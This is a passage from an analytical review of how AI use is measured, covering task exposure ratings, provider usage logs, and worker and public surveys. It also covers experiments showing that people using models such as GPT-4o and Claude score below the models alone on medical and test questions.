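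The ratings also poorly predict which possible tasks people bring to Claude. When one of two tasks that GPT-4 considered possible in 2023 has enough work use to count and the other does not, the 2023 ratings correctly identify the one in use 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 2026 ratings do so 64% to 67% of the time. So some of the tasks that looked unused in Anthropic's comparison were probably tasks that the models could not speed up much.

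Errors in the other direction matter less. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that about 44% of tasks scored below 0.5 in 2023. These tasks cannot count towards observed exposure, however often people use Claude for them, but they account for only 3% of Claude use.

Even a correct rating describes only the time a task takes. Anthropic has not observed Claude authorizing drug refills, although the task scored 1 and Massenkoff and McCrory think the score was right. They list legal constraints, software requirements, the need for a person to check the result and the limits of the models as possible reasons people don't use AI for such tasks. A clinic that is not allowed to let a chatbot authorize refills is not underusing the model.

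### Weighting by success

The ratings also don't account for how often the model gets the task right. Appel and colleagues tried to correct for this in January 2026, two months before the 94% and 33% figures came out. They had Claude read anonymized conversations and judge whether the model had done what the user wanted. They multiplied each task's success rate by its share of working time and called the sum "effective AI coverage".

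Suppose that Claude succeeds at 70% of the theatre manager's letters, 65% of her contract reviews and 60% of her accounts. Her effective coverage is then 21% + 13% + 6%, or 40%. A simple count gives 60%, because people use Claude for three of her five tasks.

The correction changed which jobs looked affected. Occupations in which Claude had appeared in almost every task mostly dropped, because it failed at some of those tasks or missed the ones that take the most time. Data entry workers rose to near the top. Claude covered only two of their nine tasks, but one of them, reading documents and typing in the data, takes up most of their day. Radiologists rose too, because Claude did well at interpreting images and writing reports. Microbiologists fell because Claude covered half of their tasks but not the laboratory work.

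The radiologists' result is open to some doubt because Claude judged its own success from the text of the conversation, where a wrong diagnosis can look as convincing as a right one. A task also needed only 15 conversations to be counted, and a patient asking about her own scan may well be counted under the same task as a radiologist. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation matched to a teacher's lecture may not shorten any lecture.

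They also reported that in 49% of jobs, Claude had by then been used for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% in their earlier work. The new figure combines all of the reports, so, like OpenAI's count of tasks ever tried, it couldn't have gone down.

Claude's success rate on its website was 70% for the simplest tasks and 66% for college-level ones. Among requests from companies' software, it fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more. Accounting for these success rates lowered Anthropic's estimate of how much AI would add to annual American productivity growth, from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 based on website use and 1.0 based on companies' requests.

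The same discount applies to the theoretical figures. If Claude succeeded at two-thirds of the tasks in the blue area, the 94% for computer and mathematical work would fall to about 63%, and the gap would be 30 points instead of 61. (Discounting the 33% as well would lower it to 22% and make the gap about 41 points.) Two-thirds may still overstate what models could do at the time, because users tend not to bring Claude tasks they expect it to fail. But the conversations date from November 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and success rates have probably risen since then.

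### Whose conversations count

Claude's users do not represent the American workforce. Yin and Ogut calculate that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise use, but only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. When Yin and Ogut adjusted Claude's conversations to match the workforce, the published relationship between observed exposure and weaker projected job growth shrank by 45%. Massenkoff and McCrory had offered that relationship as some validation of their observed exposure measure.

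The gap depends partly on Claude's total traffic, because a task counts as covered only if it makes up a minimum share of that traffic. Suppose that reviewing leases has 150 uses in a sample of four million. If programmers then double Claude's total traffic while estate agents use it as much as before, a new sample of the same size will contain about 75 uses, and the task will drop from covered to uncovered even though nobody has stopped using AI for leases. Anthropic's logs, like OpenAI's, also miss work done with other companies' products, so observed exposure understates AI use in general.

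Anthropic also infers people's occupations from what they ask, not from their actual jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents to its 2026 user survey, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. The managers were presumably using Claude to write, analyse and code, and Anthropic counted their requests as use by writers, analysts and programmers.

### What Claude users say AI can do

In the survey whose results it published in June, Anthropic asked a random sample of users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, with five possible answers from "almost none" to "nearly all". It matched the answers to a sample of each person's sessions between mid-May and early June. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

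Respondents' average answers by occupation were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure, and rose with both. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for the following year than for the present, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The expected increase was about the same in highly exposed occupations as in others.

The survey asked respondents what AI could do, not what they used it for, so their answers do not directly support Anthropic's conclusion that they "use AI for more than we give it credit for". A lawyer may believe that Claude could draft most of her letters and still write them herself. Her answer would then be evidence that she underuses the model for some reason other than not knowing what it can do. Anthropic suggests that the reports could also exceed observed exposure because not everybody in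 an occupation does every task and because the survey reached people who use AI more than most.

The answers were unsurprisingly lower than theoretical exposure, because whether AI can do a task alone is a much harder test than whether it can make the task twice as fast. An editor who can get through a manuscript in half the time with Claude might truthfully answer that AI can do "almost none" of their work alone.

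Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the experienced respondents often mentioned judgement, context and relationships with people. They may know their jobs better than beginners do, or they may have tried AI on less of their work. People who handed over whole tasks more often also thought that AI could do more, and Anthropic acknowledges that either could have influenced the other.

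The sample was unrepresentative. About 30% of respondents were computer and mathematical workers, who hold 4% of American jobs, and only 12% of respondents were women. All respondents already used Claude regularly, so the results provide no evidence about people who don't use AI.

### Rankings, sizes and numbers of people

Massenkoff and McCrory tried many thresholds and weights and found that the order of occupations hardly changed. Most of that stability may come from the easy distinction between physical work and desk work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures exposure differently, by which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning. This measure's correlation with the 2023 ratings is about 0.91 across all tasks, but only about 0.4 when tasks that fail a test for physical work are excluded.

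Which desk jobs appear to lag can depend on the data. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, compared seven exposure measures with Claude use in 586 occupations and found office and administrative work the furthest behind what its exposure would predict. In Massenkoff and McCrory's chart, the same group has one of the highest observed exposures. Adhikari used an early release of Anthropic's data that covered only conversations on Claude's website. Massenkoff and McCrory also included companies' automated requests, a growing share of which were for back-office work, and gave full credit to tasks that people or software handed over completely. The results differ because some employers had connected Claude to their systems and Anthropic had started counting that use, not because clerks had caught up with programmers.

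The ranking can therefore distinguish programmers from cooks, but it can't show whether clerks or lawyers leave more of AI's abilities unused. The size of the gap is just as uncertain. For the computer and mathematical group, it could be 28 points or 61 depending on how people worked with Claude, and even smaller if the 2023 ratings were too generous. The gap would be zero only if nearly all of these adjustments were at their limits, so people were almost certainly leaving some possible uses untried at the end of 2025.

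These figures don't show how many people use AI. A task counts as covered once it has 100 work uses in the data, so fifty people could reach the threshold by using Claude for it twice each. Suppose two occupations have 100,000 workers each, and 80,000 people in one use Claude for a certain task every day, while only fifty do in the other. If they work with Claude in the same way, the task gets the same credit in both occupations. To find out how many people could benefit from AI but don't use it, researchers have to survey workers, including those who have never used a chatbot.

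## What people say about their use and non-use

The most detailed survey of this kind covers American workers aged 18 to 64. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combines four rounds of the survey, conducted between August 2025 and May 2026, which reached nearly 14,000 workers. The economists, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and two universities, recruited respondents through a commercial online panel and weighted the answers to match the government's labour force survey. Unlike Anthropic's June survey of Claude users, theirs includes people who have never used a chatbot.

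Each worker named their occupation and saw its ten most important tasks according to O*NET. Workers ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and those who used generative AI at work also ticked the ones it regularly helped with. The answers show what share of the people who do a task use AI for it, which no provider's logs can show.

AI use was widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers used AI, but in only 40% did more than half use it. Among people who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used AI for that task, the highest rate for any task. Fewer than 3% of tasks had a rate above 50%. About four in five programmers and chief executives used AI, so people in these jobs must be using it for different parts of their work.

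The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the same survey that, in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used AI for work in the previous week. AI assisted with 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2%. If these users worked average hours, AI helped with about 16% of their work time (6.3 ÷ 39.2), or between six and seven hours of a 40-hour week, and saved them a little over two hours.

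The FRED Blog concludes that people who already used AI are relying on it more. But Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours among work users had been flat since late 2024, so most of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from new users. The average could stay flat even if experienced users were spending more time with AI, as long as newcomers start with fewer hours. Hours also become a poor measure of how much people use AI once they use agents, because someone can spend ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all afternoon.

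The pattern is similar in South Korea. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that use peaks among workers in their twenties and thirties. Professionals, managers and office staff use AI much more than service, sales and manual workers. The paper found that 51.8% of Korean workers had used generative AI for work. The American figure was 45% in May 2026, but the Korean figure seems to include people who tried AI once and stopped, so the gap doesn't show that Koreans use it more.

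### Different workers, same task

Bick and colleagues' survey provides better evidence of underuse than a list of tasks that AI could speed up. If six in ten people who prepare research reports use AI for them, many of the rest probably could too.

The task is a weak predictor of whether a particular worker uses AI for it. It accounts for about 11% of the variation in AI use, and adding age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13%. Adding the identity of the worker raises it to 44%, because some people use AI across much of their work while others doing the same tasks hardly use it at all. Identity covers everything that stays the same for a worker from task to task, including the employer's rules and whether the employer pays for a good model, so the 44% is not a measure of skill or curiosity.

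The researchers suspect that experience is part of the explanation and tested this in three ways. First, among people who used AI at work, those who had used it for at least six months used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users, after controlling for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks they did. The survey counts only tasks for which people regularly use AI, so the number can fall over time, unlike OpenAI's count of tasks ever tried. But early adopters were probably keener on AI to begin with.

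The second test tries to avoid this problem. Suppose two people in the same broad group of occupations both prepare budgets. One also writes research reports, for which many people use AI, and the other mostly inspects buildings. If people learn from experience, the report writer should be more likely to use AI for the budget. The survey found this pattern. When the nature of workers' other tasks raised their use of AI for those tasks by 10 percentage points, their use for the remaining task rose by 5 to 7 points.

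Bick and colleagues interpret this as learning that carries over. However, a firm whose staff write a lot of reports is also more likely to buy them an AI subscription, which they can then use for budgets, so access could be the cause instead. Their third test is harder to explain this way, because people whose jobs pushed them towards AI were also more likely to use it at home. Together the tests are decent evidence that inexperience holds some people back, though the effect of six months' experience is modest, at less than half a task.

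Some occupations use AI much less than their exposure would suggest. Based on the 2023 ratings, about 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use it, but only 17% do. The researchers suggest that rules on confidential records, rigid procedures and weaker technical skills may contribute. Among special education teachers, who have more freedom in how they work, 71% use AI, compared with a predicted 39%. Some of the more surprising figures, such as the 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers who use AI, may be noise. An occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and a rate near 50% among 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points.

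Two of the low figures seem to conflict with Anthropic's. Anthropic reported observed exposures of 70% for customer service representatives and 67% for data entry keyers, but only 30% and 27% of these workers said they used AI at work. Both results could be right, because Anthropic's figures include companies' automated requests. A firm can use a model for much of its customer service while most of its representatives never use a chatbot.

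### Why half of American adults don't use chatbots

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of all adults, and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work. About a quarter used them for fun and about a quarter for images, while 20% used them for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

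Pew asked the other half about five possible reasons for not using chatbots.

| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Worried about personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others would judge them | 3% | 14% |

These answers count against the simplest version of the awareness explanation. Pew Research Center found that about nine in ten adults had heard at least a little about chatbots, up from seven in ten in August 2024. But someone who has heard of chatbots may not know what they can do. A retired accountant who thinks of ChatGPT as a toy for writing poems will truthfully say she isn't interested, and so will a neighbour who has watched it explain a pension statement and still doesn't want it. Better information might change the accountant's mind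 but not the neighbour's, and the survey doesn't distinguish between them. A fairer test would be to tell people what the tools can do for them and see whether they use them more, as researchers in Denmark have done.

Among non-users, 29% call not knowing how to use chatbots a major reason, and 55% cite it at all. These groups make up about 15% and 28% of all American adults. Their other answers suggest that few of them would start using chatbots just because somebody showed them how. Since 83% of non-users cite lack of interest, at least 38% must cite both reasons (83 + 55 − 100). Only about one in five of all adults, including those who use chatbots, is highly confident using them.

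The second and third reasons in the table concern the product. Training might teach people to spot wrong answers, but checking would still take time, and training would do little for somebody who doesn't want to give a company her medical history. Pew's list didn't include cost, employers' rules or having no use for a chatbot, so it can't show how much these matter.

Most non-users do not expect to change. Pew Research Center found that 67% thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and only 21% thought it at least somewhat likely. This is roughly in line with recent experience. The share of adults who don't use chatbots fell from 66% in 2024 to 51% in 2026, so nearly a quarter of non-users have started, on balance, in about a year and a half. (Pew changed the wording of its question in between, so the comparison is approximate.)

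Pew asked only non-users for their reasons. This seriously limits the survey's value for studying overhang, which is mostly about people who already use a model but use little of what it can do. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes but not for her tax return may have different reasons from someone who uses no chatbot at all.

### Heavy users who drop some uses

Experienced users sometimes narrow what they do with AI, apparently by choice. For *The AI Power User Gets Pickier*, PYMNTS, a company that covers payments and online shopping, surveyed about 2,000 to 3,300 American consumers each month from September 2025 to July 2026. It grouped them by how often and how widely they used AI in their personal lives. The top group, which it calls power users, shrank from 11.2% of consumers to 8.5%.

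Power users also did about 1.6 fewer activities with AI on average in the summer than they had the previous autumn, and 37 of 52 activities became less common among them. The least popular activities fell by 12%, while the most popular rose by 2%. Language practice fell by almost 30%. Power users were no less likely than before to use AI for complex work, so they seem to have dropped uses that weren't worth the trouble.

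PYMNTS questioned different people each month, so its surveys can't show that any particular person cut back. Perhaps last autumn's power users still do everything they did then, and newer ones have narrower habits. The season may also matter, since more people are studying in October than in July. The monthly groups of power users are also small, with roughly 200 people in July (8.5% of 2,301).

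We would expect people who try AI for many tasks and keep the uses that work to end up using it for fewer tasks. This is a problem for any measure that treats breadth as a sign of skill, because someone who has tried AI for 30 tasks and kept 12 may be getting more from it than someone still experimenting with 20.

### What surveys and logs each miss

Providers' logs leave out non-users, and many people use chatbots from more than one company. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Google's Gemini, but only 49% used any chatbot. If respondents answered consistently, at least 19% of adults, or about two in five chatbot users, use both. Some of the light users in OpenAI's data are therefore probably heavy users of another chatbot.

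Surveys miss AI that people don't notice or don't think of as AI. Bick and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound, since a worker may not count the writing suggestions in her email program. The undercount could be large. Pew Research Center found that 63% of men and 57% of women, or about 60% of adults, read the AI summaries at the top of search results. So at least a fifth of the people who say they use no chatbot read text that a language model wrote. And while 16% of adults use chatbots several times a day or more, Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) found that 36% believe they interact with AI that often.

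People also have to guess how much time AI saves them. The survey described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) asks workers how many more hours they would have needed last week without AI, which nobody has a record of. The highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so workers who saved five hours and workers who saved twenty give the same answer.

Surveys and chat logs disagree most about what people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared the survey's breakdown of AI use across 332 work activities with breakdowns from chat logs. The correlation was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Microsoft's Copilot, where 1 would be a perfect match. The providers' logs also correlated weakly with each other, at 0.08 to 0.38.

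Much of the disagreement comes from labelling. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages were classified as editing written material, compared with 0.1% of AI use in the survey. O*NET lists editing as a separate activity for occupations that together employ only 2.4% of workers. For a lawyer, correcting a contract is part of drafting legal documents, but a classifier without information about her job would label it editing. Bick and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI use by occupation based on chat logs are likely to be inaccurate, and they list Massenkoff and McCrory's work among the studies that rely on such estimates.

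The survey makes use look more evenly spread across tasks than it is, because it counts a task once whether the worker uses AI for it hourly or weekly. When the researchers grouped the activities into nine broad categories, the correlation rose to nearly 0.6 with both ChatGPT and Claude but was still only 0.2 with Copilot. Earlier rounds of the survey, which asked about basic activities, found that writing was the most common use of AI at work, as it is in ChatGPT's logs.

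Surveys and usage logs agree more closely on how many people use AI regularly. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, compared several of them in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (2026). In Microsoft's usage data, just over 30% of working-age Americans spent at least 90 minutes a month on AI services. In a Searchlight Institute survey, 30% of respondents said they used tools such as ChatGPT at least a few times a month. Weinberg concludes that about a third of Americans use AI actively, a third occasionally and a third never. His estimate for those who never use it looks too low, since 42% of Searchlight's respondents did not report having tried such tools and 51% of Pew's did not use chatbots.

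Employers' accounts also match what workers report. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared a 2024 survey of European workers with the share of firms that said they used AI, and found a correlation of 0.86 across 303 combinations of country and industry. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 American workers in autumn 2025. Nearly half said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only about a quarter used it a few times a week or more, and 12% used it daily.

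## The same model in different hands

Surveys and logs compare people who bring different problems to different models, so they can't show how much of the gap between users comes from skill. In experiments that come closer, researchers test a model on problems with known answers, then give the same problems to people who can use that model for help. If the people score lower than the model does alone, they didn't get the full benefit of its ability, and the transcripts often show at what point this happened.

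### Members of the public with medical scenarios

In the fullest experiment of this kind, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested three models that were among the strongest in late 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes how the researchers gave the models written scenarios about ten medical conditions and recorded whether each model named the condition and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care. They then randomly assigned almost 1,300 volunteers to work through the scenarios either with one of the models or with another method, which for most was a search engine.

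*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working alone named the medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while volunteers using them named it in fewer than 34.5%. A control group using a search engine instead of a chatbot named it in more than 40%. The models alone chose the right action just over 56% of the time, and the volunteers using them about 44%. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarizes the result as the assisted volunteers doing no better than the control group.

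A patient mostly needs to know what to do, and on that measure the loss was about 12 points instead of 60. The models alone also scored well below 100% on it. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) had 22 ChatGPT models sort 45 written cases into emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model got 74% right, and newer models were no better overall. So volunteers who described their scenario perfectly would still often have received the wrong advice.

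The transcripts show that people tended to give information gradually, and that partial or irrelevant details easily misled the models. In one scenario the patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke. Two volunteers told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised them to seek immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and advised resting in a dark room.

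Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes in wording matter so much. In this case, though, the second message leaves out a standard warning sign of this kind of stroke, a headache that arrives suddenly and is the worst of someone's life. A doctor would ask about it, but the volunteer may have thought "terrible" covered it. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, also describes how patients don't always know which details are important.

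Some volunteers also ignored a correct diagnosis after the chatbot had given it. In some conversations, though, the models gave wrong, incomplete or misleading information.

The score of 94.9% also measures an easier task than it appears to. A written scenario already has the relevant facts picked out and put in order, which is work a doctor does when taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history alone led doctors to the diagnosis they finally accepted in 66 cases. The models given the written scenarios therefore started with much of the diagnostic work done. The volunteers had to pick out and order the facts for the models themselves, while acting out someone else's illness.

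### Doctors and test-takers

Doctors know which details matter, but that was not enough in an earlier trial. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians at the end of 2023 and gave half GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. All of them could use their usual reference sources. They had an hour for up to six cases drawn from real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which physicians had used GPT-4.

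The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts, scored 92%.

The trial was small, and the estimated benefit of 2 points could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such trials, therefore concludes that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The review adds that nobody tested the usual explanations for the shortfall, such as poor prompts or doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Most of the physicians were also inexperienced with these tools, since 58% had used a language model less than once a month or never before the trial.

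The marking scheme may account for some of the 16-point gap, because it gave credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis. Physicians with ten minutes per case don't write out as many findings as a model does in seconds. GPT-4's lead in diagnosing patients may therefore have been smaller than the gap in scores. A second trial at the same three institutions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians open-ended questions about how to treat patients, and the physicians with GPT-4 did score higher in that trial.

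*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) makes it possible to count where answers go wrong. It analyses 650 online workers' answers to 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard test of language models. The workers earned ten cents for each correct answer and had to chat with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, before answering. Some tried each question by themselves first. To measure the models alone, the researchers gave them the full text of each question 50 times and let them answer in free text.

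The chatbots helped workers correct 54% of their initial mistakes, and workers changed only 10% of their correct answers to wrong ones. But on maths questions, the scores of people using GPT-4o fell between those of people alone and GPT-4o alone. Only 34% of all conversations resembled the test, with the user restating the question and submitting the model's answer.

In more than 300 conversations, a user of GPT-4o submitted a wrong answer to a question that the model got right every time on its own. The model had given the user the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first message was not a close rewording of the question. Users often asked something related but vaguer, for example leaving out a number that a maths problem needed. They might have taken more care with their own questions, since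 these were worth only ten cents each.

The loss was larger for the better model. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone. When people used them, the gap was 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 for those who tried the question first. Chang and colleagues think that users sometimes caught Llama's more frequent mistakes, while their vague questions led GPT-4o to miss answers it would otherwise have got right. Someone who switched from Llama to GPT-4o in this experiment would have gained about a fifth to a third of the 25-point improvement.

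Users who trusted GPT-4o the right amount would have recovered only a little of this loss. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how people combine their own evidence with an AI's and applies it to the same two systems. A simulated user whose trust matches the AI's reliability gains about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. This fits the finding that most of the loss came earlier, in the question users asked.

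### Do newer models lose less?

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the Goh trial with a newer model. In it, 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists in France, diagnosed complex written cases of kidney disease. One group worked unaided. The other answered, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. Clinicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

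The doctors gained far more from the model than doctors did in 2023, but they still scored about 20 points below it, compared with 16 in the Goh trial. The larger gain isn't all due to GPT-5, because the unaided group had no reference sources and kidney cases this difficult left more room to improve. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so the trial can't show what happens with the models of late 2026.

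Better design seems to have narrowed the gap without a better model. *From Tool to Teammate* starts from the Goh result and tests a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through a case with the clinician. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, clinicians scored 85% or 82% with it, depending on the workflow, compared with 75% using conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. The remaining gap of 5 to 8 points between clinicians using the AI and the AI alone was at most half the gap in the Goh trial.

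Longer practice doesn't remove the loss by itself. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology training difficult biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several strong models from mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Yet the models on their own often did better than the novices using them, so the novices still left some of the models' ability unused.

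For the general public, the evidence on newer models is less direct. In the largest study, Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit users described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the basic version, the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. In the other four, the model interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, and its accuracy was on average about 28% higher.

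This supports the idea that much of the Oxford volunteers' lower accuracy came from information they never gave the model, because here the model was the same and only the questioning changed. The accuracy figures cover only the 1,228 participants, fewer than one in ten, who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. But these participants had real symptoms, and the researchers scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses directly, so a participant ignoring a correct answer couldn't lower the score.

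Models released since then still don't usually ask questions before giving advice. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues sent scripted messages from imaginary patients to versions of the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each script began vaguely, as in "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and revealed something serious later, such as diabetes and a skipped insulin dose. In 9 of 12 conversations the model gave home-care advice in its first reply. In the other three the patient wrote "chest hurt", and all three models responded with warnings and questions straight away. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice.

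The test used only four scripts and ran each one once, so it is more of a demonstration than a measurement. It does show that current models can do the interviewing but often don't by default, at least when a complaint sounds harmless. Repeating the Oxford experiment with a 2026 model and live volunteers would show how much this worsens the volunteers' results.

### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

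Records of real work cover far more people and far longer tasks than experiments do, but they lack the advantage of having everyone do the same task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a novice at that task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the month-end case it mishandles.

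The same model judged whether the user had achieved their goal. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the request, or the user confirming that it worked. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. The rates below compare people in software jobs with people in other jobs, on sessions of the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month.

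| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

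"Abandoned" has a narrow meaning here. It covers sessions that failed and in which nobody, human or model, had written a line of code.

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate. Reaching the intermediate level adds at least 13 points of verified success, and everything above it adds at most 5. For partial success the figures are 14 points and 1. In the average session, the user makes about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This division of work is a likely reason for the pattern, because it requires the user to know what a correct result looks like. A bookkeeper with a few years' experience can tell Claude that the totals have to match the bank statement, and can see when they don't. Knowing the finer points of accounting law would help her only in the occasional session that involves them.

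A background in programming matters less, because it mostly helps with the part of the work that Claude does. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers, though Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted.

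The comparison probably overstates how well people outside software do with a coding agent, because a lawyer who installs one and keeps using it is not a typical lawyer. Anthropic also inferred occupations from the transcripts and could do so for only about 70% of sessions.

Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt typically set off about 5 actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while an expert's set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap reflects the kind of work experts bring. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and more than 400% in the raw figures.

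The method creates some of the correlation between expertise and success. Users who ask Claude to run the tests get a higher expertise rating for knowing what to check, and passing tests count as the evidence required for verified success. Two people could get equally good code but have different verified success rates because only one asked Claude to run the tests. The expertise ratings also come from a model that reads the finished conversation. If Claude handles a request badly, the user may struggle and look like a novice, so in some sessions the failure could cause the low rating.

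The partial-success results are less open to the first problem because they don't require hard evidence, and they show the same jump from novice to intermediate. Experts' troubled sessions had about twice the estimated value of novices', which suggests that the experts were stuck on harder problems. The gap in recovery might be wider if both groups faced equally hard problems. Expertise very likely helps people get more from Claude Code, but its true effect on success could be quite a bit smaller than the doubling in the table.

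### Habits and length of experience

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic also checked 9,830 ordinary conversations with Claude for 11 behaviours that suggest a person is using AI well. Users questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations, noticed that it might be missing context in 20.3% and checked important facts in only 8.7%. They refined the result over several messages in 85.7%. These conversations showed 2.67 of the other behaviours on average, twice as many as the rest, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output...* Longer conversations give any behaviour more chances to appear, so this doesn't establish that refining makes people more careful. Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common when Claude produced something finished, such as a small app or a document, but users may have tested or read it outside the chat,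 where Anthropic couldn't see.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced Claude users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to succeed at them. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* adds that the sample was a million conversations from one week in February, that "experienced" meant at least six months of use, and that the difference remained after controlling for the task, the model and the country. Anthropic interprets this as people learning to use Claude, but some of the difference must come from people leaving. Someone who gets poor answers in the first month is more likely to give up, so the users who remain after six months would have a higher success rate even if none of them had learned anything. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week.

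### Knowing the subject, phrasing the request and judging the answer

All of these studies measure a mixture of three skills. A user has to know enough about the subject to see what matters, put the request in a form the model can work with, and decide whether to accept the answer. Anthropic's expertise rating combines all three, because giving precise directions depends partly on phrasing and making corrections depends on judgement. The comparison between occupations is good evidence for Anthropic's finding that knowledge of the subject matters more than knowledge of coding, but it can't show that subject knowledge matters more than the ability to phrase requests or judge answers.

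The medical experiments required different combinations of these skills.

| Experiment | What users had to do | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford volunteers | Describe a case without medical training, then judge the reply | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Goh and colleagues | Question the model as doctors, then judge the reply | 92% | 76% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Judge a ready-made suggestion as doctors | 77.1% | 57.5% |

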